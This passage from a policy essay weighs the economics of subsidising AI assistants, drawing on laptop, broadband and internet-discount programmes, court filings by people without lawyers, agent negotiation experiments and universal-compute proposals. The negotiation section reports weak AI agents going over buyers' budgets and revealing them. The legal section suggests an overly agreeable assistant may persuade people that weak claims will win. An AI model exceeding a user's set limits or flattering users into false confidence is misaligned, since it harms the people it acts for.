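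Pew did not ask about price, so its survey cannot show how many people price deters. Unlimited text chat on ChatGPT is free, though, so price can explain little of the gap in basic use among people who have a phone. Price matters more for stronger models and long agent runs. But few people with high incomes pay for AI, which suggests that many users are content with the free version or get a better one at work.

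**Devices and connections** matter more in poor countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) identifies electricity, data centres, internet access, digital skills and language as the conditions for AI use. A free subscription does not help someone without electricity. In the United States, about 80 per cent of people with incomes under $30,000 have a mobile data plan (Horrigan, *The Affordable Connectivity Program Creates Benefits That Far Outweigh the Program's Costs*). A phone with mobile data is enough for using a chatbot but poorly suited to checking a long report or supervising an agent.

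Developers can lower the language barrier for a whole country at once. Japan was among the countries where AI use grew most in early 2026, and Microsoft credits part of that growth to models' better Japanese. If AI handles a country's language badly, the government might therefore do more good by paying for training data than by paying for citizens' accounts.

Employers' rules affect both whether people use AI and which model they use. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* finds that people with an employer-paid subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans. People who pay for their own subscriptions fall in between. Employers presumably buy subscriptions for the staff who need them most, so this doesn't show how much the subscriptions increase use.

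### Free computers for children

The nearest precedent for giving people an AI assistant is giving them a computer. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) recruited 1,123 pupils who had no computer at home, in grades 6 to 10 at 15 Californian schools. They gave free computers to a randomly chosen group and tracked all the pupils' school records.

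The pupils used the computers, but the computers had no effect on grades, test scores, credits earned, attendance or discipline. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest benefits or harms. The time pupils spent on homework did not change either, which may be why their grades stayed the same. The number of computers provided was therefore a poor measure of whether the programme helped pupils at school.

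One Laptop per Child tested the same idea on a larger scale, with programmes in more than 40 countries. In Peru, researchers randomly chose which of 531 rural primary schools would receive laptops. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* reports no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) used ten years of records to look for later benefits. Pupils from the laptop schools were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university, and did no better in their secondary-school work. There was some evidence that the laptops slowed pupils' progress from one grade to the next.

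The laptops made pupils better at using computers, but not at reasoning or other cognitive skills. Teachers received some training, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class. The programme closed the gap in devices and part of the gap in computer skills, but had no measurable benefit for pupils' education. The data do not rule out other benefits, such as better jobs later in life.

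### Broadband for Norwegian firms

Norway's experience is closer to what may happen when employers adopt AI. A public programme built broadband access points there, but limited funding delayed them in some areas. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) compares firms that got broadband at different times because of these delays, which had little to do with how well the firms were doing.

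Broadband raised the productivity and wages of skilled workers and lowered those of unskilled workers. The largest productivity gains went to some groups of college graduates, including those in science, according to IZA's *Broadband internet makes low-skilled workers more dispensable*. Akerman and colleagues suggest that broadband helped with abstract work that varies from day to day and replaced people in routine work. For example, an office clerk who used to pass orders between branches might have had to move to a less suitable task.

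Free home broadband from the government would not have undone this clerk's loss, which came from the employer's use of the technology. A free AI account has the same limit if an employer buys agents that do the account holder's work. AI may affect different workers than broadband did, since it can do abstract tasks that broadband could not. In the first American pay data after ChatGPT, the return to schooling fell slightly, the opposite of what happened in Norway.

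### Cheap internet for poor households

The Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) is the best test of a subsidy for a monthly service. From January 2022 until its money ran out in 2024, this American government programme took up to $30 a month off poorer households' internet bills. A household qualified if its income was no more than twice the poverty line or if a member took part in certain welfare programmes. Many companies sold a basic plan for about $30, so a family could go online for almost nothing.

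The Georgetown Center for Business and Public Policy reports that fewer than half of eligible households, about 23 million, enrolled in the Affordable Connectivity Program, a US broadband subsidy. It found that enrolment was higher in counties with more local government employees and a strong presence of large internet companies. Even when an offer is free, people still need someone to tell them about it and help them apply.

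Most of those who enrolled already had internet service. In a survey by the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the programme, 21.8 per cent said they had no service before joining. Horrigan estimates that among households that used the discount for a wired connection, 22 per cent were new to home broadband, 23 per cent had previously lost service, and 55 per cent would probably have stayed connected anyway.

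### The cost of one new user

If a programme pays for many people who would have bought the service themselves, each person it brings in costs more than the subsidy:

cost per new user = subsidy per recipient ÷ share of recipients who would otherwise go without

A $30 monthly discount costs $360 a year per household. If 22 per cent of recipients are new, the programme subsidises about 4.5 households for each one it connects, which costs about $1,640 a year ($360 / 0.22).

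The 22 per cent figure is disputed. Ford (2024), in *Broadband Inequality in the Era of Subsidies*, calls it nearly meaningless because many ACP households had come from an earlier emergency subsidy or from companies' discount plans. They would have answered that they already had service, even if one of these had first brought them online. The objection is fair, but Ford's earlier study, *Emergency Broadband Benefit, Lifeline, and Affordable Connectivity Program*, found that the emergency subsidy did not materially increase adoption. Most of the new users the survey missed would therefore have come online through the companies' discounts. Another weakness is that the survey was emailed to 110,000 households and only 5,317 replied (Light Reading, *Majority of ACP households will see service disruptions if program ends*). People who seldom go online are less likely to answer an email.

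Counting only newcomers also leaves out families who lose their connection when money is short. Horrigan assumes that each of these households would otherwise have been offline for two months of the year. Two months is a sixth of a year, so adding a sixth of the 23 per cent to the 22 per cent gives about 26 per cent, which lowers the cost of a full year's extra connection to about $1,390.

Galperin and colleagues compared eligible and ineligible households in census data from before and after the programme began, so they did not rely on the survey question. The share of households with any internet at home rose by 4.7 percentage points more among eligible households than among ineligible ones. Enrolment doubled over two years to just under half of eligible households, averaging roughly a third. If 33 of every 100 eligible households enrolled and 4.7 of those 33 gained a connection, about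 14 per cent of recipients were newly connected.

| What counts as a gain | Share of recipients | Yearly cost of each gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every household that receives the discount | 100% | $360 |
| New households, plus two months for those that had lapsed | 26% | $1,390 |
| New households, from recipients' own answers | 22% | $1,640 |
| New households, from census data | 14% | $2,550 |

The last figure could still be too low. Almost all richer households were online before 2022, so their share could hardly rise, and some of the poorer households' gain may be catching up that would have happened anyway. The rise in fixed broadband, which is better for working from home, was only about 1 percentage point. Since 44 per cent of recipients used the discount for a wired line, each new fixed connection would have cost about $5,000 a year.

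### What the other recipients gained

Unlike money spent on an unused laptop, a subsidy for a family already online does some good, because it leaves the family $30 more each month for food or rent. Fruits and Stout (2023) argue that the programme succeeded mainly in keeping existing subscribers connected. According to Ford, 29 per cent of participants in the government's survey said they would drop the subsidized service if the programme ended, and 16 per cent would be left with no service at all. But if the aim is to relieve poverty, cash would do the same and let the family choose how to spend it.

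Advocates also claim large indirect benefits. Horrigan estimates $1.92 in benefits for every dollar spent, about half of it from lower bills. The rest depends largely on assuming that each newly connected household gains $2,200 a year in income, a figure from a study of a discount plan offered by the cable company Comcast. Sawadogo (2026) gets a similar range of $1.28 to $1.91 in *Effects of Subsidies on Welfare and Market Structure*, using a mathematical model of the broadband market, though he had to estimate how many people chose each plan.

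Brattle's *Paying for Itself* (2025) goes further and claims that savings on healthcare alone were four times the programme's annual cost of $7.3 billion. Those savings come to about $1,250 a year for each recipient household. If only the newly connected households produced them, each would have had to save about $5,700 a year, which is hard to believe.

Researchers have studied the effect on jobs more carefully. Galperin and colleagues found that the programme raised employment among eligible women aged 25 to 54 by almost 1 percentage point, with no detectable effect on men. They calculate that this increase amounts to 180,000 more women in work, together earning $6.2 billion a year, slightly more than the programme cost. Women in the programme were also more likely to work from home, especially if they had children.

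That calculation stretches the evidence. The estimate comes from people with incomes close to the eligibility limit and may not hold for much poorer women. The effect is also surprisingly large. Fixed broadband spread to only about 1 per cent more eligible households, so new connections could explain the whole effect only if nearly every one had put a woman in work. The recovery from the pandemic may explain part of it, as may more reliable service for families who already had broadband. Still, the study gives reason not to judge a subsidy only by how many people it connects.

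### The same sum for AI

Suppose a government offers 100 adults a $20-a-month AI plan, and 50 of them already use an assistant. All 50 current users accept, along with 10 people who had never used one. The 60 plans cost $14,400 a year, or $1,440 for each new user. That is close to the ACP's result but a worse bargain, because those 10 people could already have had free accounts, and the publicity may have persuaded them rather than the subsidy.

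The result changes if the aim is to give people a stronger model than they would otherwise have. Perhaps 3 of the 100 would have bought the plan themselves, so the other 57 recipients get something they would not have bought, at a cost of about $250 each. Subsidizing paid plans is therefore an efficient way to move existing AI users to a better tier, though it is an expensive way to create new users.

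Whether the better tier is worth $250 to them is a separate question. Some people turn down a $20 plan because they can't afford it, and others because the free version does all they need. Limiting the subsidy to poorer households would reduce the total bill, but it would barely reduce the share of recipients who would have paid anyway, since that share is already tiny at every income.

### Where an assistant differs from a laptop

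The Peruvian laptops needed a teacher who knew what to do with them, whereas an AI assistant can explain how to use it. A person can ask in plain words, often in their own language and out loud, how to upload a form or what to type next, and can keep asking until the explanation makes sense. In the research brief *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto and colleagues suggest studying whether AI could support more personalized teaching.

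There is some evidence that this difference matters. In the Argentine experiment, less educated people gained most from an assistant after only a short tutorial, and nothing comparable happened in California or Peru. But the Argentines had all the facts in front of them. The British adults describing imaginary illnesses often left out symptoms, and an assistant cannot easily correct a mistake its user doesn't know about. People who are more skilled at using AI may therefore still gain more from it, even when the tool can give lessons.

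An assistant also cannot teach people who never use it. Lack of interest is the major reason Americans most often give for not using one, and the Danish workers did not change their habits when researchers told them how much time they could save. The people most likely to reach non-users are those who already deal with them, such as librarians, teachers, employers and local officials. Enrolment in the ACP was higher where there were more of these officials.

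When a broadband subsidy ends, a family may lose its connection, but a person who loses a subsidized AI plan can usually fall back on a free one. The harm from ending an AI subsidy is therefore the difference between the two plans, plus the loss of any work the person had come to rely on the better plan to do.

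## When one person's access helps or harms others

A subsidized AI plan can be worth $500 a month to the person who gets it and still be a poor use of public money, because anyone who gains that much from a $20 plan has good reason to buy it. The economic case for a subsidy depends on externalities, which are benefits or harms to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller.

### How large a subsidy should be

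People keep using AI until a little more use is worth no more to them than its price, and they usually ignore what it does for others. Counting everyone, use should continue until, for the last unit,

benefit to the user + benefit to others = cost of supply

People will use AI assistance up to the efficient level if the price equals the cost of supply minus the benefit to others, so the efficient subsidy equals that benefit. The British economist Arthur Pigou developed this reasoning in 1920. It also supports a tax on use that harms others. If use both helps and harms others, the government should subsidize the net benefit or tax the net harm.

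Suppose an AI plan costs $20 a month to supply. A volunteer who would use it to translate health leaflets values it at $12, and her neighbours would gain $15. The plan is worth $27 in total, but she won't buy it at $20. A $15 subsidy cuts her price to $5, and she buys it. If the government gives everyone the same subsidy, a freelancer who values the plan at $500 saves $15. A third person, who values it at $8 and helps nobody else with it, also buys it, although it costs $12 more to supply than it is worth.

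This rule can identify which uses deserve government support on efficiency grounds alone. Like Samuelson's rule for public goods, it does not account for wealth, so it cannot determine whether fairness requires giving poor people an assistant.

### Who else benefits

**Shared knowledge** fits the rule best, since it is a public good that AI use can produce. Daniotti and colleagues linked AI use to extra public code, which may be an example, though they did not measure how useful the code was to others. A government can target this benefit by paying for AI in projects that must publish their results.

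**Better-informed citizens** are, in theory, a strong example of how one person's access can help others. A voter who understands a ballot measure helps everyone it affects, but one vote almost never decides the result, so voters have little selfish reason to study it. Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents could help citizens draft policy proposals and run campaigns, but warn that well-funded groups could use large numbers of agents to overwhelm public consultations. Neither effect has been estimated reliably enough to set the size of a subsidy.

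The benefit of **cheaper public services** is easier to price. If an assistant costs $1 to help someone complete a benefits form correctly, and this saves the office $6 in staff time, the office gains $5 by paying for that help. It doesn't need to pay for the applicant's other uses of the assistant, such as planning a holiday. Sharp and colleagues warn that if offices redesign their services around agents, people without one could find it harder to get what they are entitled to.

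Knowledge of how to use AI can spread from one person to another. For example, anyone can copy the list of topics that seemed to help beginners in the Texas course. This is a reason to pay early users to test methods and publish what works, but a weaker reason to keep paying once the methods are common knowledge.

### Who else bears the cost

Customers who pay full price for tokens already cover the chips and electricity they use. If their demand makes chips more expensive, that mostly transfers money from other buyers to sellers. Their use does harm others through pollution from power stations, grid upgrades that other households pay for, and slower service when computing capacity is short. All three harms grow with the number of tokens, so agents that run all night do more harm than short chats. Charging data centres for pollution and grid costs would address these harms more directly than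 keeping people from using AI.

The harm from misinformation is hard to price. A wrong answer about a vaccine can reach people who never asked the assistant anything, and a general subsidy pays for wrong answers as well as right ones. Deliberate misuse can do far more damage, but safeguards are a better response to it than changing the subsidy.

AI also lets people send more documents than anyone can read. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives the example of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023, when it was receiving five times the usual number. A court cannot stop taking filings in the same way. The paper examines more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone had no lawyer had stayed near 11 per cent for two decades, but it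 reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. By mid-2025, these cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries (motions, responses and orders) in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. They do not claim to prove that AI caused the surge, because everyone got access at once, which left no comparison group. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, use prisoners' petitions as a rough comparison. Self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to these petitions, or 5.7 after they allowed for an earlier upward trend. All three work for a company that makes tests of legal AI.

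Their model shows why cheaper drafting brings in new cases. A person represents themselves when the value of the claim, v, lies in the range

d / s ≤ v ≤ (p − d) / (w − s)

where d is the cost of drafting the documents, p is a lawyer's fee, and s and w are the chances of winning alone and with a lawyer. Below this range a claim isn't worth bringing, and above it a lawyer is worth the fee. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while a person alone wins a fifth of the time. If drafting takes $1,000 worth of effort, people represent themselves in claims worth between $5,000 and about $13,300. If AI cuts that effort to $200, the range becomes $1,000 to $16,000.

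Someone with a $1,500 claim can now expect to win $300 on average for $200 of effort. If the court and the other side spend $2,000 on the case, they bear ten times the filer's cost. But the claim may be just, and a lender who expects borrowers to sue has more reason to obey the law. That deterrence also benefits other people, and counts of filings don't measure it.

### Contests

Some of AI's private benefits come entirely at another person's expense. Suppose two people are in court over $1,000 and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Either can pay $20 for AI help that raises the buyer's chance to 60 per cent if the opponent has none. The table shows what each can expect to end up with, after paying for any help.

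| | Ben buys no help | Ben buys help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana buys no help** | Ana $500, Ben $500 | Ana $400, Ben $580 |
| **Ana buys help** | Ana $580, Ben $400 | Ana $480, Ben $480 |

If only Ana buys, she gains $100 at Ben's expense, or $80 after paying for the help. Whatever Ben does, she is $80 better off buying, and the same is true for him. So both buy, the odds return to 50 per cent, and together they have spent $40 without improving either one's chances.

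If Ben cannot afford the help, a government can restore fairness by paying his $20. But the two sides still have only $1,000 to divide, so the spending adds value only if the court's decisions become more accurate. Suppose help for both sides, at a total of $40, raises the chance of a correct ruling from 70 to 80 per cent. The spending is worthwhile if a correct ruling is worth over $400 more to society than a wrong one. That is likely when a family could wrongly lose its home, and less likely when two companies are arguing over an invoice.

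A guaranteed minimum may not even restore fairness if the richer side buys something better. In a simple model of contests, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

chance of winning = own strength / (own strength + opponent's strength)

Suppose a tenant's chance of winning a dispute with a landlord equals the tenant's share of their combined strength. If the tenant has a strength of 1 and the landlord has 9, the tenant has a 10 per cent chance. A free AI assistant that triples the tenant's strength raises that to 25 per cent, but if the landlord then buys an agent that triples theirs too, the tenant is back at 10 per cent. The landlord's ability to cancel the tenant's gain is the best argument for equal access to frontier AI, but equality could become expensive because each side has a reason to outspend the other.

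When the number of jobs or university places is fixed, AI help for one applicant can come at another's expense. If ten people apply for one job and an assistant polishes every letter, nine are still rejected. The employer may also make a worse choice, because a careful letter is no longer good evidence of a careful applicant. But AI can improve the choice when it helps a good engineer who writes badly describe their work. Help with a university application essay mostly changes who gets in, whereas a student who learns calculus from an AI tutor still knows calculus after a rejection. Public money therefore does more good when it pays for tutoring than for help with essays.

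### When agents bargain for people

Haggling over a price also benefits one side at the other's expense, at least when the sale would go ahead anyway. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and homes. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak buyers paid up to about 2 per cent more, and weak sellers accepted 9.5 per cent less on average and 14 per cent less at worst.

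Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as a fall in profit, but their figures compare sale prices. The percentage fall in profit would be larger. For example, a dealer who buys a car for $80 and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100 loses almost half the profit. Weak agents also exceeded their users' limits more often. The smallest Qwen model went over the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then accepted a price above the listed price.

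Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. These models are now old, and the employees exchanged goods only from a run in which everyone had Opus, so the deals in the two mixed runs were never carried out.

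The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals by either model at about 4 on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Anthropic sells the stronger model and tested only its own staff, so the advantage may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But if customers cannot tell when a weak agent is costing them money, they cannot judge whether an upgrade is worth its price. A government could help by publishing independent tests of how well agents bargain, which would cost much less than buying everyone a better agent.

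Buying everyone the same class of model would not make bargaining equal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Stronger models created more value in total, but a model's maker predicted how that value was split better than its strength did. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. When the companies' best models bargained with each other, Qwen's did worst as the seller.

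The person instructing an agent may also affect the outcome. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), results depended on who wrote the agents' instructions, and they varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

Some of what agents do in a negotiation benefits both sides. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment where 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, proposals written by AI created more value for the group than proposals the players wrote themselves. Anthropic's employees completed about two more deals each when Opus represented them. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A simple program that checks each deal for a loss before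 the agent accepts it would prevent most of this harm without a frontier model.

The case for a subsidy is therefore weaker than the size of the advantage suggests. Paying 2 per cent less for a $30,000 car saves the buyer $600, enough for 30 months of a $20-a-month plan, but the seller loses the same $600.

### Legal help for people without lawyers

Courts differ from car sales because everyone has an interest in courts reaching the right answer. Unequal help is also easiest to see in court. Nearly 92 per cent of landlords in Los Angeles eviction cases had lawyers in 2023, compared with about 14 per cent of tenants, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), Frazier argues that public access to AI could give people without lawyers a real chance. He cites a study led by the Stanford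 law professor Julian Nyarko, in which law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors 75 per cent of the time.

The study is good evidence that AI can explain the law. Professors from 14 American law schools wrote 40 questions of the kind first-year students ask about contracts, and the professors and two Google AI tools answered them (beSpacific's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*). The professors compared the answers without knowing who had written them. They flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers and 12 per cent of their colleagues' as harmful to a student's learning, according to the ABA Journal.

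A student's question already contains the relevant facts, while a tenant has to work out which facts matter. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, make this objection to legal AI tests in general, because experts prepare the material the models receive. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates read about real civil cases and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The law students included 86.6 per cent of the key details, and the others 68.1 per cent. Many tenants never ask; more than half of those in the Los Angeles cases filed no answer with the court.

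Results from actual lawsuits are discouraging so far. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied civil rights and similar federal cases brought without a lawyer, using features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably drafted. These complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs with AI-drafted complaints won 6.4 per cent of the cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4 per cent for the others, but this difference could easily be chance.

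This does not show that AI made anyone's case worse. As Cohen-Sasson points out, easier drafting may encourage people to bring weaker cases, and an assistant that agrees too readily may persuade them that they will win. Many recent cases are still open, and those that end early are more likely to be dismissals. If the success rate holds while more people file, more will win. But the new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release.

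Earlier online help for tenants also gives reason for caution. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel reports on an Arizona study that gave tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, find defences and fill in forms automatically. As described in the report, the website did not use AI. It had no effect on whether tenants came to court or how their cases ended overall, and it made Hispanic tenants more likely to face an order returning the home to the landlord.

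There is better evidence for helping the court itself. When a defendant does not respond, the court can rule for the other side by default, and in Los Angeles only 6 per cent of people sued over debts respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 such rulings there. In 4 per cent, the court should have refused to grant the judgment because of a serious defect in the case, and in 10 per cent it should have awarded the creditor less. They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the evidence for its conclusion. In an experiment with 66 law students, those using it were 6 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster.

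The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so at a 4 per cent error rate, about 1,200 people would lose cases that the court should have thrown out. The assistant could protect them even if they have never used AI or opened the court's letter. But its makers ran the trial, and the students had more time than court lawyers, who spend about four minutes on each case. At that pace, a year's requests take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job, so the court should compare the assistant with hiring two or three more lawyers, who might catch as many errors.

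### Which uses have the strongest claim

AI tools that help courts and public offices make correct decisions, and AI for research that anyone can use, have the strongest claim to public money. Both benefit people who never use the assistant themselves, and the government can pay for these specific uses instead of general accounts.

Legal help for people whose opponent has a lawyer comes next. A court case is a contest, but the public gains from a correct result. The evidence favours an assistant that asks for missing facts, warns people about deadlines and weak claims, and passes hard cases to a lawyer. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court plan to test the assistant for default judgments and another tool that collects missing facts and refers people to legal help. Funding more such trials makes sense before any court offers the tools to everyone.

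Using AI to polish job applications or haggle over prices has the weakest claim to public support, because one person's gain is mostly another's loss. A general account would also pay for these uses, so its advocates have to rely mainly on fairness or on the value of letting people decide for themselves what they need help with.

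## Proposals to give everyone an allowance of AI use

An AI allowance is a guaranteed amount of AI use or computing power for each person, whatever they earn. Benefits to third parties cannot justify paying for everything people do with AI, so advocates of a general allowance mostly appeal to justice.

### The claim of justice

Sharp and colleagues outline an idea they call "universal basic agency". It builds on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society distributes "primary goods" fairly. These are things people need whatever they want to do with their lives, such as basic freedoms, opportunities and income. An AI agent that can contest a bill, plan a business or teach a language might also serve almost any aim. If so, citizens have a claim to one as a matter of justice.

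About half of American adults don't use chatbots, however, and most of them give lack of interest as a major reason. It is hard to argue that everyone needs something so many people turn down for free. But Sharp and colleagues think the claim is strongest where agents become the way people get access to services and opportunities. Few people needed an email address in 1985, but it is hard to apply for a job without one today. If benefits offices and employers start to expect applicants to have agents, people will need one even if they aren't interested. The argument therefore depends partly on a forecast that agents will become necessary, and governments can influence whether that happens by keeping in-person and telephone services open.

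Sharp and colleagues want everyone to have agents good enough to be effective, "even if others can deploy more powerful or more numerous systems". Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, describe a similar attitude that the economist James Tobin called "specific egalitarianism". Tobin observed that many people accept unequal incomes but want everyone to have adequate food, housing and medical care. Some later economists took his idea to mean a dislike of any gap between what rich and poor people consume. That reading supports equal access to the best AI assistants, whereas Tobin's supports giving everyone a useful one.

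The two standards are harder to separate when agents compete. An agent that could negotiate well enough last year may be too weak this year, so a sufficient bargaining agent has to keep up with other people's agents. Full equality also has drawbacks. Sharp and colleagues warn that limiting the most powerful users could hold back innovation, and that redistributing computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone.

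Rawls allowed income inequality when it leaves the worst-off better off than equality would. By that reasoning, paid tiers are just if they fund a better free tier than poor people would otherwise have. They are harder to defend if a company keeps the free tier worse than it could be to protect sales of paid tiers.

### Cash or AI use

Income is already one of Rawls's primary goods, so a government could give people money and let them decide whether to spend it on AI. Economists have traditionally preferred cash to transfers in kind, which are goods or services given instead of money. A government might give each person either $20 a month in cash or a $20 AI credit that nobody can sell. A designer who already spends $30 a month on AI does equally well either way, because the credit frees up $20 of her own money. A cleaner would spend $2 of the cash on AI and $18 on food. If he values $20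 of AI use at $7, the credit leaves him $13 worse off than the cash.

Neither of them prefers the credit, yet governments give a great deal of aid in kind. Currie and Gahvari calculate that about 93 per cent of American public spending on children in 2002 went on services such as schooling and health insurance. They conclude that the main reasons for giving aid in kind are paternalism and taxpayers' concern about what poor people consume.

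Giving people AI use instead of cash is paternalistic, but this paternalism is easiest to defend for children, because parents who receive cash may not spend it on their child's education. The case for an allowance is therefore stronger for pupils than for adults, provided that the assistant helps pupils learn.

Currie and Gahvari use the example of a rich person who has 525 and a poor person who has 100 to illustrate taxpayers' concern. The rich person cares somewhat about how much the poor person consumes of one good, such as food. If the government takes 125 from the rich person and gives it to the poor person as food, the poor person consumes 125 of food, but if it gives cash, the poor person buys only 112.5. The poor person slightly prefers the cash, but the rich person's satisfaction at the extra food outweighs the difference. Taxpayers may well feel this way about food for a hungry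 family, but it is less obvious that they do about a stranger's use of a chatbot.

Transfers in kind can also help a government that cannot tell who is poor. Everyone has a reason to claim free cash, but people who can afford a large flat won't apply for a small public one. A public assistant with an older model and modest limits might sort people the same way, since a lawyer with a paid plan would have little use for it. This works only if people must choose between the public service and a private one. A credit towards any plan would attract the lawyer too. Deterring the rich also requires keeping quality low, which conflicts with the aim of giving everyone an effective agent.

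Giving people a fixed quantity of a good protects them when its price rises. *In-kind transfers as insurance*, a study of food transfers in India, shows that this protection is valuable if prices tend to be high when people most need money, as they are for poor Indian households. An allowance of AI use would also protect people against a price rise or a cut in usage limits. But the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling, so this protection is worth less for AI than for rice.

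A bulk discount may be a better reason to give people AI use instead of cash. If a government can buy a $20 plan for $12, everyone who values the plan at more than $12 gains more from it than from $12 in cash, though the cleaner would still prefer the cash.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) raise another problem in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, output comes from physical capital, human thinking and AI, and AI has the most unequal ownership of the three. A tax on capital makes incomes more equal if the government pays the proceeds to everyone in equal amounts. If it subsidizes AI with them instead, incomes become less equal, because the subsidy benefits the people who own AI.

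Suppose a government taxes AI companies $20 per person and uses the money to buy everyone a $20 plan that costs $8 to supply. The companies get their $20 back and keep $12 of it after costs. If people received the $20 in cash, the companies would get back only what people chose to spend on AI. The model leaves out what the assistance is worth to its users, so it doesn't show that they would be worse off with the plan than with cash. But it gives a government good reason to bargain hard over the price.

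Experiments with cash payments don't settle whether cash or an allowance of AI use is better. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, describes one in Stockton, California, that gave 125 residents $500 a month. In the first year, full-time employment rose more than twice as fast among them as in a comparison group. A larger study, funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and an early improvement in well-being faded by the second year. These payments were 25 to 50 times as large as a $20 monthly allowance, and neither experiment offered AI use instead of money.

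### Altman's compute and shares

Altman suggested "universal basic compute" on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. As TechSpot reported, he wondered whether everybody might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He did not say how large each slice would be or who would pay for it, though OpenAI would presumably be the supplier.

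The right to resell matters a great deal because, as Currie and Gahvari point out, a transfer people can sell is in practice cash. The cleaner could sell his slice to a law firm and pay rent with the proceeds, despite Weeks's objection that nobody can pay rent with compute. A government could also send him money directly, so that he wouldn't have to sell anything. In the same interview, Altman said that people would make good decisions if someone just gave them money.

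Unlike a fixed payment, a slice of compute has a value that depends on the success of AI. "You own like part of the productivity," Altman said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. If each person owned a fixed share of OpenAI's computing power, the slice would grow whenever the company built a data centre. It could still lose value if the price of computing power fell faster than demand for it grew.

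By 2026, Altman had moved further towards ownership. He said he no longer believed in a universal basic income as much as he once had, and proposed "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper called for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. Gardels notes that OpenAI did not say how to finance the fund, but that Altman had elsewhere suggested an annual levy of 2.5 per cent of large companies' market value, payable in shares.

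Such a levy on a company worth $1 trillion would raise $25 billion in shares a year, or about $94 for each of America's roughly 265 million adults. At a 4 per cent return, $94 yields less than $4 a year. The fund would need levies on many companies over many years before it paid people a meaningful income. Because it would pay dividends rather than provide AI use, a tenant with a court date next week would still have to buy an assistant.

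Growiec and colleagues give the best argument for ownership, but it applies to a future in which AI does every valuable task better than people. In their model, the supply of chips and robots would then limit growth, and nearly all income would go to their owners. Revenue from a tax on tokens would shrink as a share of the economy, while broad ownership of physical capital would keep incomes more equal. They add that people must not be able to sell their holdings or accumulate other people's, or the equalizing effect would collapse. Altman's proposed right to resell could fit this rule if people could sell this month's computing time but not their claim to next month's.

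### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

OpenAI has also proposed giving people access itself, without naming an amount. The "Right to AI" that Lehane set out in August 2025 covers useful free tools but not the frontier. He wanted the tools to keep improving and people to be able to take their data and preferences to another provider. Governments would teach people to use AI, buy it for public services, and speed up planning for power stations and data centres. The companies would pay for the free tools, as they already do, and recipients would have nothing to sell.

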